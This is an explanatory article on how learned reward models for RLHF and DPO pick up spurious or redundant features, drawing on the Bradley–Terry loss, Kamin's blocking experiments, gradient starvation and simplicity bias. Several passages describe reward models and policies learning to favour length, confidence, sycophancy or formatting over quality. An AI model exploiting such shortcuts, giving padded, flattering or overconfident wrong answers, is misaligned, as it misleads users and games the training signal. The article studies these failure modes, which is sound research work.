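# Spurious correlations and redundant features in learned reward models

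## What does a reward model learn from, and when is a feature spurious or redundant?

A reward model scores responses to prompts. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to write answers that people prefer. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers collect comparisons. An annotator, either a person or another language model, sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one, and the reward model learns to score the picked responses above the others. But better responses also tend to be longer, more confident and more agreeable than worse ones, so a model can get many comparisons right by tracking one of those properties instead of quality. Researchers call such a property a spurious feature, and a model's reliance on it a shortcut.

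### One comparison, one bit

Suppose a user asks what temperature water boils at on the summit of Everest. Response A is "About 70 °C. Air pressure up there is roughly a third of what it is at sea level, and water boils once its vapour pressure matches the pressure of the air around it." Response B is "Probably 100 °C, I think." The annotator picks A.

Suppose an annotator prefers response A, which is right, to response B, which is wrong. A is also several times as long as B, contains no hedge and gives a reason. The dataset keeps only the prompt, the two texts and one bit for the winner, so nobody can tell from it which of these properties decided the choice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes this problem as causal ambiguity, because training fits the label without capturing which dimensions decided the preference or how much each one weighed. The dataset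 doesn't record whether the annotator would still have picked A if it had read "70 °C, maybe", because that comparison never took place. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) applies the potential-outcomes framework to reward models. This framework treats causal questions as comparisons between an outcome in the data and one that was not observed.

Annotators often know more about their preferences than a binary label records. In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes interfaces with a five-point scale that includes a tie, and an early eight-point scale without one. Developers reduced the eight-point answers to a binary signal before training the reward model. He also points out that the preferred answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, because it was only judged better than the alternative shown, and both can be wrong.

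### From labels to scores

In practice a reward model is usually a transformer language model with a scalar head, an added output that turns the model's internal state at the last token into one number, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that A beats B is then

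P(A beats B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. A margin of 0 means even odds, and a margin of 2 means that A wins 88% of the time. Training adjusts the model to minimise the average of

−log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)).

This loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 2.13 at a margin of −2. Its slope is also about a seventh as steep at 2 as at −2. So the model learns little more from a pair it already gets right by a wide margin, whichever feature produced that margin.

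Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead of assuming that true scores exist. They prove that, up to constants, the loss measures the gap between the model's win probabilities and the actual ones, averaged over pairs and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. This gap is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If some set of scores can reproduce the actual win probabilities, the best-fitting model reproduces them on the pairs that the data compare. This guarantee concerns which item wins, so the model's scores reflect quality only as far as the labels do.

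In one of their special cases, winners and losers come independently from two sources, such as a strong and a weak language model. The matching score is then log(p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)), the log of how much more likely the strong model is to write y than the weak one. Any trait found in the strong model's answers but not in the weak model's therefore raises the score, even if it doesn't make any answer better.

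### How developers use the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection, which samples n responses from a language model, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model unchanged, and only the ranking of the responses matters.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of policy, written π. The usual objective is the average reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence from a reference policy π_ref (normally the model before this stage). The penalty keeps the policy from drifting far from text it would plausibly have written. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, recall, the best policy under this objective has a closed form:

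π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

Here the size of the scores matters as well as their order, so two reward models can rank every pair of responses the same way and still produce different policies. With β = 0.5 and a reward gap of 1 between two responses that the reference policy writes equally often, the optimised policy writes the higher-scoring one about 7 times as often as the other. Doubling every score keeps the ranking the same but raises that ratio to about 55.

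Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, skips the separate reward model. Solve the formula above for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from the margin between two responses to the same prompt. The remaining term, β times the log-ratio, is the implicit reward. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy on the comparisons. Because the data and the loss are the same, DPO has the same ambiguity as the Everest example.

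The dependence on features becomes explicit for a log-linear policy, one whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of features. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, show that DPO then amounts to logistic regression on the feature differences between winner and loser. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, split the margin accordingly:

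margin = β (θ_c · Δφ_c + θ_s · Δφ_s).

Δφ_c contains the differences in core features, which determine how good a response is, and Δφ_s contains the differences in spurious features. The weights θ_c and θ_s measure the change from the reference policy. In this setting, a shortcut is a θ_s that training has moved away from zero.

### Spurious is about quality, redundant is about the label

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues base their analysis on an invariance assumption, which is that human preferences stay the same when the spurious features change and the core features (which they call "causal") are held fixed. They also say that a feature can be spurious even though it influences annotators, as when annotators prefer longer responses with the same content. Taken literally, the two statements conflict, because these annotators' preferences change when only length changes. Defining spuriousness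 by the quality of the response rather than by the annotator's choice resolves the conflict.

Lamparth and colleagues do this. Let R be the true reward, meaning how good the response really is. A feature φ is spurious if

E[R | x, other features, φ] = E[R | x, other features].

In words: once the prompt and the other features are known, learning φ does not change the expected quality. Lamparth and colleagues evaluate this on an audit distribution, a fixed set of prompts and responses on which one tests a reward model. Redundancy is the same kind of condition with the label L in place of R, and it concerns the training data:

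P(L | x, other features, φ) = P(L | x, other features).

For a comparison, "features" means the differences between the two responses. Both definitions depend on which features are listed. If accuracy is left off the list, length may start to predict quality, because long answers are more often accurate.

The following invented pairs have two core features, accuracy and instruction-following, and assume for simplicity that length has no value of its own.

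| Pair | More accurate | Longer | Follows instructions better | Annotator picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | equal | A |
| 2 | B | B | equal | B |
| 3 | equal | equal | A | A |
| 4 | equal | equal | B | B |
| 5 | A | B | equal | A |

In pairs 1 to 4, accuracy and instruction-following together predict every label, so length is redundant. Length and instruction-following together also predict every label, so accuracy is redundant too, even though it is a core feature and the one people would most want the model to learn. Instruction-following is not redundant, because it is the only feature that differs between the responses in pairs 3 and 4.

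In pair 5, length points to the wrong answer, so accuracy now carries information that the other columns lack, while length remains redundant. A spurious feature can also be non-redundant. If annotators tend to pick the longer of two equally good responses, length helps predict the label, so it is no longer redundant, but it is still just as spurious.

The definition of spuriousness can mislabel a feature that affects quality. If accuracy and length always moved together in the audit data too, accuracy would count as spurious, because knowing it in addition to length would not change the expected quality. Lamparth and colleagues rule this out by assuming that almost every response has a counterpart that differs in the feature being tested and matches on all the others. They concede that this assumption is fragile for text, because an answer's length limits how many exclamation marks it can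 contain, so the two cannot vary independently.

Partially informative features, which reflect quality only some of the time, are hard to classify. Length is the usual example, though a disputed one. A longer answer may cover more of the question, or it may be padded with hedges and flattery. Because expected quality changes with length on at least some prompts, the test counts length as a whole as relevant, including the padding. Lamparth and colleagues accept this and call their two-way split a summary of a continuous spectrum.

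### Two ways to end up with a shortcut

A reward model can learn to favour confident answers because the annotators favoured them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions annotators who reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Lambert lists sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth), verbosity, formatting habits, and prefix bias, where the opening of a response affects the choice too much. In all these cases the labels favour the wrong property, so a model that fits them perfectly will reward it too.

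The problem may not show up as a poor fit either. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses annotators who fall back on default preferences, for example for familiar formats or concise answers. Bradley–Terry scores can represent a consistent default exactly, so the learned reward includes it and reverses the order of a pair wherever the default outweighs the difference in quality that the annotator noticed.

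The preferences that labels reflect depend on who gave them. Lamparth and colleagues cite a measurement by Findeis and colleagues in which the rule "prefer neutrality over information" reproduced 58.0% of the human labels on the relevant part of the PRISM preference dataset, but only 40.8% on the relevant part of Chatbot Arena. They also cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated identical responses under a shared rubric. Agreement was very low (0.09 to 0.30 on a coefficient where 1 is perfect). Interviews showed that the systematic differences came from incompatible clinical frameworks rather than carelessness, so it is not obvious what the correct label would be in such a case.

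The second source of error remains even when every label is right. The annotator picked the Everest answer because it was true, but the model learned to reward confidence. If labels depend only on core features, every spurious feature is redundant once the core features are known, but the model may still rely on it. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, make the strong claim that this happens even with no misspecified preference data and in the limit of infinite data. This seems to conflict with the guarantee of Pukdee and colleagues that a sufficiently flexible model recovers the true win probabilities whenever Bradley–Terry scores can express them. However, the two results hold under different conditions, since the theorem behind the strong claim linearises the loss and takes the averages and correlations of the feature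 differences as given.

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) provides some experimental evidence from DPO by comparing training on preference data from a single pair of generator models with training on data from a larger pool of models and a judge. Training should look similar on both if the policy is mainly learning the intended preference, but it differed substantially. The paper attributes the gap to additional systematic signals in the single-pair data, which let the policy raise its margins and comparison accuracy without a corresponding improvement. The log-ratio formula gives reason to expect this when two fixed models write the winners and the losers. The evidence is indirect, however, because training curves alone do not show which habits the policy picked up.

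More careful annotators can fix labels that favor confident responses, but they can do little if the reward model learns to favor confidence from labels that are already correct.

### What comparisons leave open

Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt doesn't change the margins, so the probabilities and the loss stay the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that the zero level of a reward model is therefore arbitrary for each prompt. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another. This is mostly harmless, because best-of-n selection compares responses to the same prompt, and the added constant cancels in the formula for the optimal policy.

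Features that always vary together are a more serious problem. Let the score be a · accuracy + b · length, and suppose that in every training pair the two responses differ by the same amount d on both features. The margin is then (a + b) · d, so the data can determine only the sum a + b. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) all give exactly the same loss, whether there are ten such pairs or ten million. In a pair like the fifth in the table, where A is one unit more accurate and B is one unit longer, the three models give A margins of 1, −1 and 5. The second model prefers the less accurate response, and nothing in the training data would have distinguished it from the other two. Lamparth and colleagues similarly argue that many reward functions explain the same preference data whatever the sample size, and that a spurious feature can then be indistinguishable from a relevant one.

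Real features rarely overlap this perfectly. A large dataset will include some short correct answers that beat long wrong ones, and these pairs contain the information needed to tell accuracy from length. But a model that already predicts most labels from length may not learn from them. Psychologists long ago observed a similar problem in animals, which they called blocking.

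## Does a model that already has one good predictor still learn from a second?

The classic demonstration of blocking comes from rats. Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, taught hungry rats to press a bar for food. He occasionally switched on a signal for three minutes and gave the rat a brief electric shock at the end. A rat that has learned that the signal predicts a shock presses less while it is on. Kamin measured this with a suppression ratio, which is the number of presses during the signal divided by the total number during the signal and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means that the signal has no effect, and 0 means that the rat stops pressing during the signal.

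Kamin gave some rats 16 trials with a noise as the signal, then 8 trials with the noise and a light together. When he then switched on the light alone, their median ratio was 0.45, so they hardly reacted to it. Rats that had only the 8 combined trials had a ratio of 0.05. Both groups had seen the light followed by a shock eight times, but the rats trained on the noise first behaved almost exactly like rats that had never seen the light before (0.44).

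Kamin's other results show that the pretrained rats did notice the light. Of 153 rats trained on the noise, 106 showed less suppression on the trial when the light first appeared, and 17 showed more. The rats also learned about the light very quickly when it predicted something new. When Kamin added the light and stopped giving shocks, the suppression ratio rose to 0.31 after one trial without a shock. Rats that heard the noise alone without a shock were still at 0.02.

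Changing the shock could also prevent blocking. Kamin raised the shock from 1 to 4 milliamperes when he added the light, and the ratio for the light alone fell to 0.14. Using the stronger shock from the start gave a ratio of 0.36, so the increase mattered more than the shock's strength. He concluded that an animal learns about a signal only if the outcome surprises it.

*Application of a Prediction Error Theory to Pavlovian Conditioning in an Insect* mentions that some researchers have had difficulty replicating blocking in rats. This matters less for reward models, because we can derive the competition between features from the loss function.

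### One prediction error for all cues

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned surprise into a formula. In the notation of Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026), in *PALMS*, a software package for simulating such models, the strength V of a cue x changes on each trial by

ΔV_x = α_x · β · (λ − ΣV).

λ is the most strength that the outcome can support (zero if the outcome does not occur), and α_x and β are learning rates for the cue and the outcome. The sum runs over all the cues present on the trial. Earlier rules had subtracted only the cue's own strength, so each cue learned as if it were alone.

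With λ = 1 and a combined learning rate of 0.2, 16 trials of the noise alone bring its strength to 1 − 0.8¹⁶ = 0.972. This leaves an error of 0.028 to divide between the noise and the light. Eight trials with both then raise the light's strength to only 0.014, compared with 0.49 without the earlier noise trials.

*A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* describes how the shared error can also weaken two cues even when the reward always follows them. Suppose an animal learns the cues separately until each predicts the reward by itself. If the experimenter then shows both cues together with the usual reward, their predictions add up to more than the animal receives. The error is negative, so both cues lose strength. Rescorla observed this loss in an experiment.

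Rival theories explain selective learning through changes in attention. In Mackintosh's theory, animals attend most to cues that predict well, while in Pearce and Hall's, they attend most to cues with uncertain consequences. Fixman and colleagues point out that there is evidence for both, so the formula is not a complete account of animal learning, though it is very close to how a reward model learns.

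### The same sharing in the reward model's loss

Let p be the probability that a reward model gives to the actual winner of a comparison. The slope of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the margin is then −(1 − p). If the score is a weighted sum of features, one training step changes the weight of each feature by

learning rate × (1 − p) × (winner's value − loser's value).

The factor 1 − p is the same for every feature in the pair. It acts as the prediction error, so it shrinks when the features together already predict the winner. DPO has the same factor, multiplied by β and computed from the implicit reward instead of the score.

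Suppose feature A is +1 in a pair when it points to the winner and −1 when it points to the loser, and it is right in 90% of pairs. A model that has only A fits the data best with a weight of ln 9, or about 2.20, which gives p = 0.9 on the pairs where A is right. The factor 1 − p is then 0.1 on the pairs A gets right and 0.9 on the pairs it gets wrong.

Now add a feature B with a weight of zero. The average push on its weight is

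0.9 × 0.1 × (B's average where A is right) + 0.1 × 0.9 × (B's average where A is wrong).

If B copies A, including its errors, the two averages are +1 and −1 and the push is zero. If B is also right in 90% of pairs but makes its errors independently of A, both averages are 0.8 and the push is 0.144. If B is always right, the push is 0.18.

| Feature B | Push before A is fitted | Push after A is fitted | Weights after long training |
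|---|---|---|---|
| Copies A | 0.40 | 0 | A 2.20, B 0 |
| 90% right, independent errors | 0.40 | 0.144 | A 2.20, B 2.20 |
| Always right | 0.50 | 0.18 | A falls towards 1.10, B keeps growing |

A linear model already fitted to A learns nothing from a copy of A, but it still learns from a feature B that adds new information. It learns B more slowly at first, because the gradient on B's weight starts at 36% of what it would have been without A. With enough training, the independent feature reaches the same weight as A, and the feature that is always right accounts for most of the margin.

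Kamin's rats similarly ignored a redundant light and learned quickly from an informative one. The zero in the table is also harmless as long as A and B always occur together. It becomes a problem if A is a spurious feature such as length, B is a core feature, and the policy later writes long, bad answers.

### When new information gets neglected anyway

The example favours B because A is wrong fairly often. If A gets a fraction a of the pairs right and B gets them all right, the push on B once A is fitted is 2a(1 − a), which falls from 0.18 when a is 90% to about 0.02 at 99% and 0.002 at 99.9%. Half of that push comes from the pairs that A gets wrong. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, an A that is right 99.9% of the time gets ten pairs wrong. If B tracks quality and annotators mislabelled five of those ten, the ten pairs give B no net push.

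*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a report on training language models to reason in Cantonese, contains a real case of a predictive signal nearly disappearing. Its developers ran DPO on models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. The smaller model often skipped its reasoning block, the passage where it works through a problem before answering, and the judge gave low marks for that. The presence of a reasoning block was therefore enough to tell the winner from the loser in 88.1% of the smaller model's pairs, but in only 1.3% of the larger model's.

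The smaller model reached 98.5% accuracy on held-out pairs after 100 of 724 steps and gained only 0.7 points after that. Its gradient varied by four orders of magnitude and was logged as zero at some steps. The developers conclude that most of the steps in the run carried no information. The larger model levelled off at 92.6% accuracy, and its gradient stayed steady throughout.

This fits the calculation, but the two runs also differed in model size, data and batch size. The developers did not test which other features the smaller model had failed to learn. They also wanted the reasoning block, so the run shows a loss of signal but not a harmful shortcut.

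Stopping training early makes a model more likely to neglect the second predictor. Suppose A and B are both always right, and A already has a weight of 5 when B first appears. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, B takes about 113 times as long to reach a weight of 1 as it would if both had started from zero. B eventually reaches that weight, but developers often train for a single pass through the data with a learning rate that shrinks towards zero. Optimisers such as Adam complicate the estimate because they scale each step by the recent size of the gradients, so a small gradient doesn't always mean a small step.

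Regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights, can remove a weak feature. Suppose B is right in 60% of pairs, independently of A, and the penalty is 0.05 per unit of weight. On its own, B would start with a push of 0.1, and the model would learn it. Next to a fitted A, the push is 0.044, which is less than the penalty, so B's weight stays at zero. Weight decay, which is more common, penalises the square of the weight, so it shrinks B's weight without removing B.

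All these calculations assume that the model already computes B and only has to choose its weight. A neural network also has to build the feature in its earlier layers. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, analyse a network with one hidden layer. In their simplest case the contribution u of a feature to the score grows at the rate

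2 · ‖x‖ · u · (1 − p),

where ‖x‖ is the size of the input. The current contribution u appears in its own growth rate, so features that start small also grow slowly.

If two features of equal size feed one score through separate paths of this kind, the ratio of their contributions never changes. If A starts at 0.1 and B at 0.01, A contributes 4.18 to the margin and B contributes 0.42 when the model reaches 99% confidence. In a linear model with the same start, the contributions end up almost equal, at 2.34 and 2.25. A small head start therefore matters much more in a network with several layers than in a linear model, and a feature may get one because it is easier to extract.

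### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also coined the name gradient starvation, for frequent features that prevent a network from learning rarer ones. In their theorem, every example of a class contains feature x₁, a fraction f of those examples also contains x₂, and neither feature occurs in the other class. Training stops once the network classifies every example of the class with confidence 1 − δ. Under some conditions on the starting weights, the network's confidence on an example that contains only x₂ is then at most

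1 / (1 + e^(−f · ln((1 − δ)/δ))).

If one example in ten contains x₂ and training stops at 99% confidence, the network can reach at most 61% confidence from x₂ alone. Continuing training to 99.99% raises that limit only to 72%. For the limit to reach 99%, the network would have to assign odds of about 10²⁰ to 1 from x₁ alone.

They call the rare feature x₂ extremely informative because it never occurs in the wrong class. But in the training data x₂ never occurs without x₁, so it is redundant, and ignoring it doesn't hurt performance on that data. The theorem is about what happens when x₂ later appears without x₁.

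Tachet des Combes and colleagues took a set of cat and dog photographs, brightened every dog picture and darkened every cat picture. A standard network trained on the altered pictures classified similarly altered test pictures with 100% accuracy, but got only 43.2% of the original test pictures right, worse than guessing. The training pictures still showed the animals' shapes, but brightness alone was enough to tell cats from dogs.

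*Gradient Starvation* (2020) develops the idea into a general theory. It opens with a toy problem in which a network with 500 hidden units learns to separate two classes of points on a plane. In one arrangement, no straight line separates the classes, and the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly opens a narrow gap between the classes. The network then separates them by the horizontal coordinate alone, although this boundary runs very close to the points. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and the Adam optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

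The theory treats a wide network as approximately linear in its parameters. It splits the training data into directions, each with a strength s and a final response z, which measures how much the trained network uses that direction. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the response to feature 2, that is, if

dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0.

The paper proves this for two features of unequal strength that occur together in some examples, when the model is trained with logistic loss and weight decay. The theorem concerns the fully trained model, so more training would not remove the effect. But it shows only that the response to the weaker feature decreases, and the decrease may be small. The features are mathematical directions in the data, which may not match qualities a person would name, such as accuracy or length.

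The paper proposes spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the square of the network's output. This penalizes high confidence, so the strong feature can't drive the error on an example all the way to zero, and some signal remains for learning other features. In a reward model, the penalty would apply to the margin. It could not help if the second feature were an exact copy of the first, because the margin would then depend only on the sum of their weights.

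The paper's best-known test trains a network to tell low handwritten digits from high ones, using coloured images and labels that are wrong a quarter of the time. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of the images in one training set and 80% in another, but in only 10% of the test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling, not far below the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images.

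This is weaker evidence of starvation than it appears. Colour predicts the label correctly in about 85% of the training images and shape in 75%. A model that weighted both correctly would give colour a weight of 1.73 and shape 1.10, so it would still predict the label that colour indicates whenever the two disagreed, and it would get about 10% of the test images right. Spectral decoupling does better by giving colour less weight relative to shape than the training data justify. The paper also acknowledges tuning the methods with access to the test data.

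An experiment on celebrity photographs gives better evidence. A network was trained to tell blond hair from dark hair, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training pictures. With ordinary training, its accuracy was 94.6% on average but only 40.4% for the worst group, blond men. Hair colour was visible in all the pictures, so the network had not used information that would have corrected its errors. Spectral decoupling, which had four separately tuned settings, raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy to 91.6%.

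Neither paper treats starvation as always harmful. If the dominant feature predicts equally well on new data, ignoring the other features may keep a network from fitting chance patterns in the training set.

*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) uses the term "gradient starvation" for a different problem. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares each response with the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. If all the responses in a group get the same reward, none differs from the average, and the group gives no gradient. In one run with groups of four, this happened in 69% of the logged groups. This problem doesn't involve competition between features, so the results aren't evidence about overlapping features in a reward model.

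### Features met in sequence and features met together

Kamin's rats learned about the noise before they saw the light, but a reward model usually trains on shuffled comparisons, so all its features are present from the start. This difference in order matters when one feature copies another. If A is already fitted when its copy appears, A keeps the whole weight of 2.20 and the copy gets none. If both start from zero, they get the same update at every step and end up with 1.10 each. For a linear model with two features that each add information, such as the pair with independent errors, the order affects only how long training takes.

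Kamin also found that features can compete even when they are introduced together. He trained rats from the start on a light combined with a quiet noise, and after eight trials the ratio was 0.03 for the light and 0.42 for the noise. Psychologists call this overshadowing. When the noise was louder, the rats learned both signals.

He thought that rats learn the stronger signal first, and that this then blocks them from learning the weaker one during the same trials. To test this, he used a stronger shock, which makes rats learn every signal within a few trials. The rats no longer learned the light before the noise, and the overshadowing disappeared, although the noise was as quiet as before.

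The same could happen in shuffled preference data. A reward model might learn length within the first few hundred comparisons and have little error left by the time it begins to represent accuracy. Developers can also create a real sequence if they continue training an old reward model on new comparisons.

### Blocking depends on the update rule

Blocking doesn't happen in every system that learns associations, as linear transformers show. These language models store what they read in a running memory, and different versions update it by different rules. *Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) shows that the update in one version, DeltaNet, is mathematically identical to the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Basic linear attention instead uses a Hebbian rule, which strengthens an association whenever a cue and an outcome occur together, regardless of what the memory already predicts.

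Qiao measures blocking as the share of the normal response to a cue that earlier training on another cue prevents. For non-overlapping cues and a learning rate α, with n earlier trials, this share is

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ for the error-correcting rule, and 0 for the Hebbian rule.

With α = 0.2 and n = 16 the formula gives 0.972, which matches the noise and light example above. The number of later trials with both cues makes no difference.

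The Hebbian rule lacks the factor 1 − p, so in the A and B example the push on B is B's average value. This is 0.8 whether B is a copy of A or an independent feature with the same accuracy, and whether or not the model already uses A. A Hebbian learner therefore never blocks, but it counts the same evidence twice when B is a copy of A.

The effect was much weaker in small trained models. In one-layer networks that Qiao trained on a general association task, the blocking score was 0.084 with the error-correcting rule and 0.002 with the Hebbian one. A second measure gave 0.103 and 0.017. Ordinary softmax attention, which most language models use, doesn't correspond exactly to either rule and showed almost no blocking (0.014).

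All of this happens in the memory a model builds while it reads a text, with its weights fixed. Training a reward model changes its weights, so Qiao's measurements don't apply directly to it. The argument for blocking in reward models relies instead on the factor 1 − p in their loss.

No published study seems to have run Kamin's two-phase experiment on a reward model, so the link to blocking is still an inference. A simple version could first train one model on pairs where the longer response wins, and a control model on pairs where an unrelated feature decides the winner. Both models would then train on the same new pairs, in which the winner is longer and also contains a worked example. Finally, both would score pairs that differ only in the worked example. If blocking occurs, the worked example should raise the score less in the model that learned length first than in the control. If the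 new pairs also include some where the winner is shorter and only the winner contains a worked example, this difference should shrink as training continues.

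## Which of two overlapping features does a network come to rely on?

How much a network relies on a feature depends on both the feature's predictivity, which is how often it agrees with the label in the training data, and its availability, which is how easily the network can extract and use it. Length is highly available, because a model can estimate it without processing what the response means. Accuracy is less available, because checking it requires knowledge of the right answer. So even if the more accurate response wins 90% of comparisons and the longer one only 80%, a reward model may come to rely on length.

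### Easy features that beat better ones

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. Half of each list contained an easy feature, which a single layer of a network can compute. The other half contained a hard feature, an exclusive-or, where no single input correlates with the label and the network has to combine several. The hard feature always had a predictivity of 0.9, while the easy feature's varied between runs. They then tested each trained network on lists where only one of the two features still predicted the label. When the easy feature had a predictivity of 0.8, the network already relied on it more than on the hard one.

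When the two features disagree, an ideal classifier would instead follow the hard one, which is right in 69% of those cases if the features make their errors independently. However, the networks trained on only 256 examples, which is a small number for learning an exclusive-or.

Hermann and Lampinen also tried to decode each feature from the network's last hidden layer. They could recover the easy feature even when it didn't predict the label, but could recover the hard feature only when the network was using it. A network that relies on a shortcut may therefore never have learned the better feature.

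They found a similar preference in image networks. When two properties of an object each predicted the label perfectly, the networks favoured colour over shape, and shape over texture. Before training, colour was also the easiest of the three for a linear classifier to read from the networks, and texture was the hardest.

Relying on an easy feature isn't always a mistake, because it may carry information of its own. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, therefore compared networks with a Bayes-optimal classifier, which makes as few errors as the data allow. They built each input x from two hidden numbers, a shortcut z_s and a core feature z_c:

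x = α_s · z_s · w_s + α_c · z_c · w_c.

Here w_s and w_c are fixed random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Raising α_s makes the shortcut larger in the input, and so more available, without changing its predictivity. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's reliance on it.

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks preferred the larger one. When the shortcut was 64 times as large as the core feature, they relied on the shortcut too much even when its predictivity was 0.85. Deeper networks had a stronger bias toward the larger feature, and networks without nonlinear units had little bias.

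Hermann and colleagues also analysed a very wide network with one hidden layer. It has no availability bias with linear units, but with ReLU units, a common nonlinear type, it is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a · μ, where a is the feature's size in the input and μ grows with its predictivity. A predictivity of 0.9 gives μ = 1.28 and a predictivity of 0.8 gives μ = 0.84, so the network is more sensitive to the weaker predictor once that feature is more than about 1.5 times as large as the other. The proof relies on several approximations, and the difference between the features first appears in a ninth derivative, so the result indicates the direction of the bias but not its size.

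Hermann and colleagues found the same effect with photographs. They trained a standard image network to tell water birds from land birds, using images in which the bird itself predicted the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background fell much further than an optimal classifier's would have. Accuracy rose again when they removed patches of the background or removed its colour.

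In these experiments the features competed to predict a single label. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) removed the competition by training networks to report an easy and a hard feature through separate outputs. The networks learned both perfectly, yet the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. There were exceptions, such as residual image networks that represented shape more strongly than colour although colour was easier to learn.

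### More data can change the preferred feature

The tendency of networks to learn simple functions is known as simplicity bias, though researchers disagree about what makes a function simple. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, measure simplicity in bits. Imagine sending someone the labels of a dataset whose inputs they already have. You can send a model first, and then only the information needed to correct its predictions. For N examples the total is

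bits for the model + N × (bits per label, given the model).

The theory is that networks learn the model with the smallest total number of bits needed to describe the model and to encode the labels using it. Each label takes 0.72 bits to encode with a feature of predictivity 0.8, and 0.47 bits with one of 0.9. If the more predictive feature takes 500 more bits to describe, it gives a smaller total only after about 2,000 examples. With 256 examples, as in Hermann and Lampinen's experiment, it would save only 65 bits on the labels. On this account, their networks preferred the easy feature partly because the dataset was small.

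Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to classify images of handwritten digits as low or high. In one version, the colour of the digit also predicted the label, though less reliably than its shape. Networks used this colour shortcut when they had little data and shape when they had more. In another version, the images carried small watermarks, a shortcut that was more complicated to learn than shape but predicted the label better. With enough data, the networks switched from shape to the watermarks.

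The number of comparisons in preference data could similarly affect which feature a reward model relies on. With few comparisons, the model might learn to favour longer responses, while with very many it might learn to recognise which language model wrote a response and score the response by how often that language model wins.

The dataset sizes at which the networks switched features correlated closely with the theory's predictions (0.976). However, Marty and colleagues estimated each feature's complexity by training networks on that feature alone and adding up the excess loss before they had learned it. The experiment therefore shows that how quickly networks learn each feature on its own predicts when they will switch between features. It is weaker evidence that simplicity in any deeper sense causes the switch.

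More data also helps only if training lasts long enough to use it. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained small networks on parity features. A parity feature of size d is a string of d bits. The label depends on whether the number of ones at about half of the positions is odd or even, and the network has to discover which positions matter. Longer strings make the feature less available, and flipping some of the labels makes it less predictive, so Paren could set availability and predictivity separately.

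When training was fixed at 10,000 steps, a small transformer did best with a medium amount of data. The following results are for an 18-bit feature.

| Training examples | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% |

With 2,400 examples the transformer memorised the data, and with 80,000 it learned nothing in the fixed number of training steps. When Paren gave it ten times as many steps for the 80,000 examples, it learned the feature perfectly. Simpler fully connected networks improved steadily with more data, even without extra steps.

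Paren also tested five weak features with a predictivity of 0.6 alongside a strong one that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network fitted the data almost perfectly but mostly failed to use the strong feature once it had 10 or more bits. When every batch contained new examples, the fully connected networks improved, but the transformer often did worse. This is a concern for reward models, which are transformers and often see each comparison only once. But Paren's networks started from random weights, and the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the fully connected one, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of architecture alone.

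### Which features of a text win

Researchers in 2026 ran similar tests with 37 features of ordinary text, including tone, hedging, formality and lying. In one test, all the code in the training data was in Spanish and all the prose was in English, so a classifier could separate the two groups equally well by language or by the presence of code. The researchers then tested the classifier on English code and Spanish prose, where the two features predict different labels, and it classified them by language.

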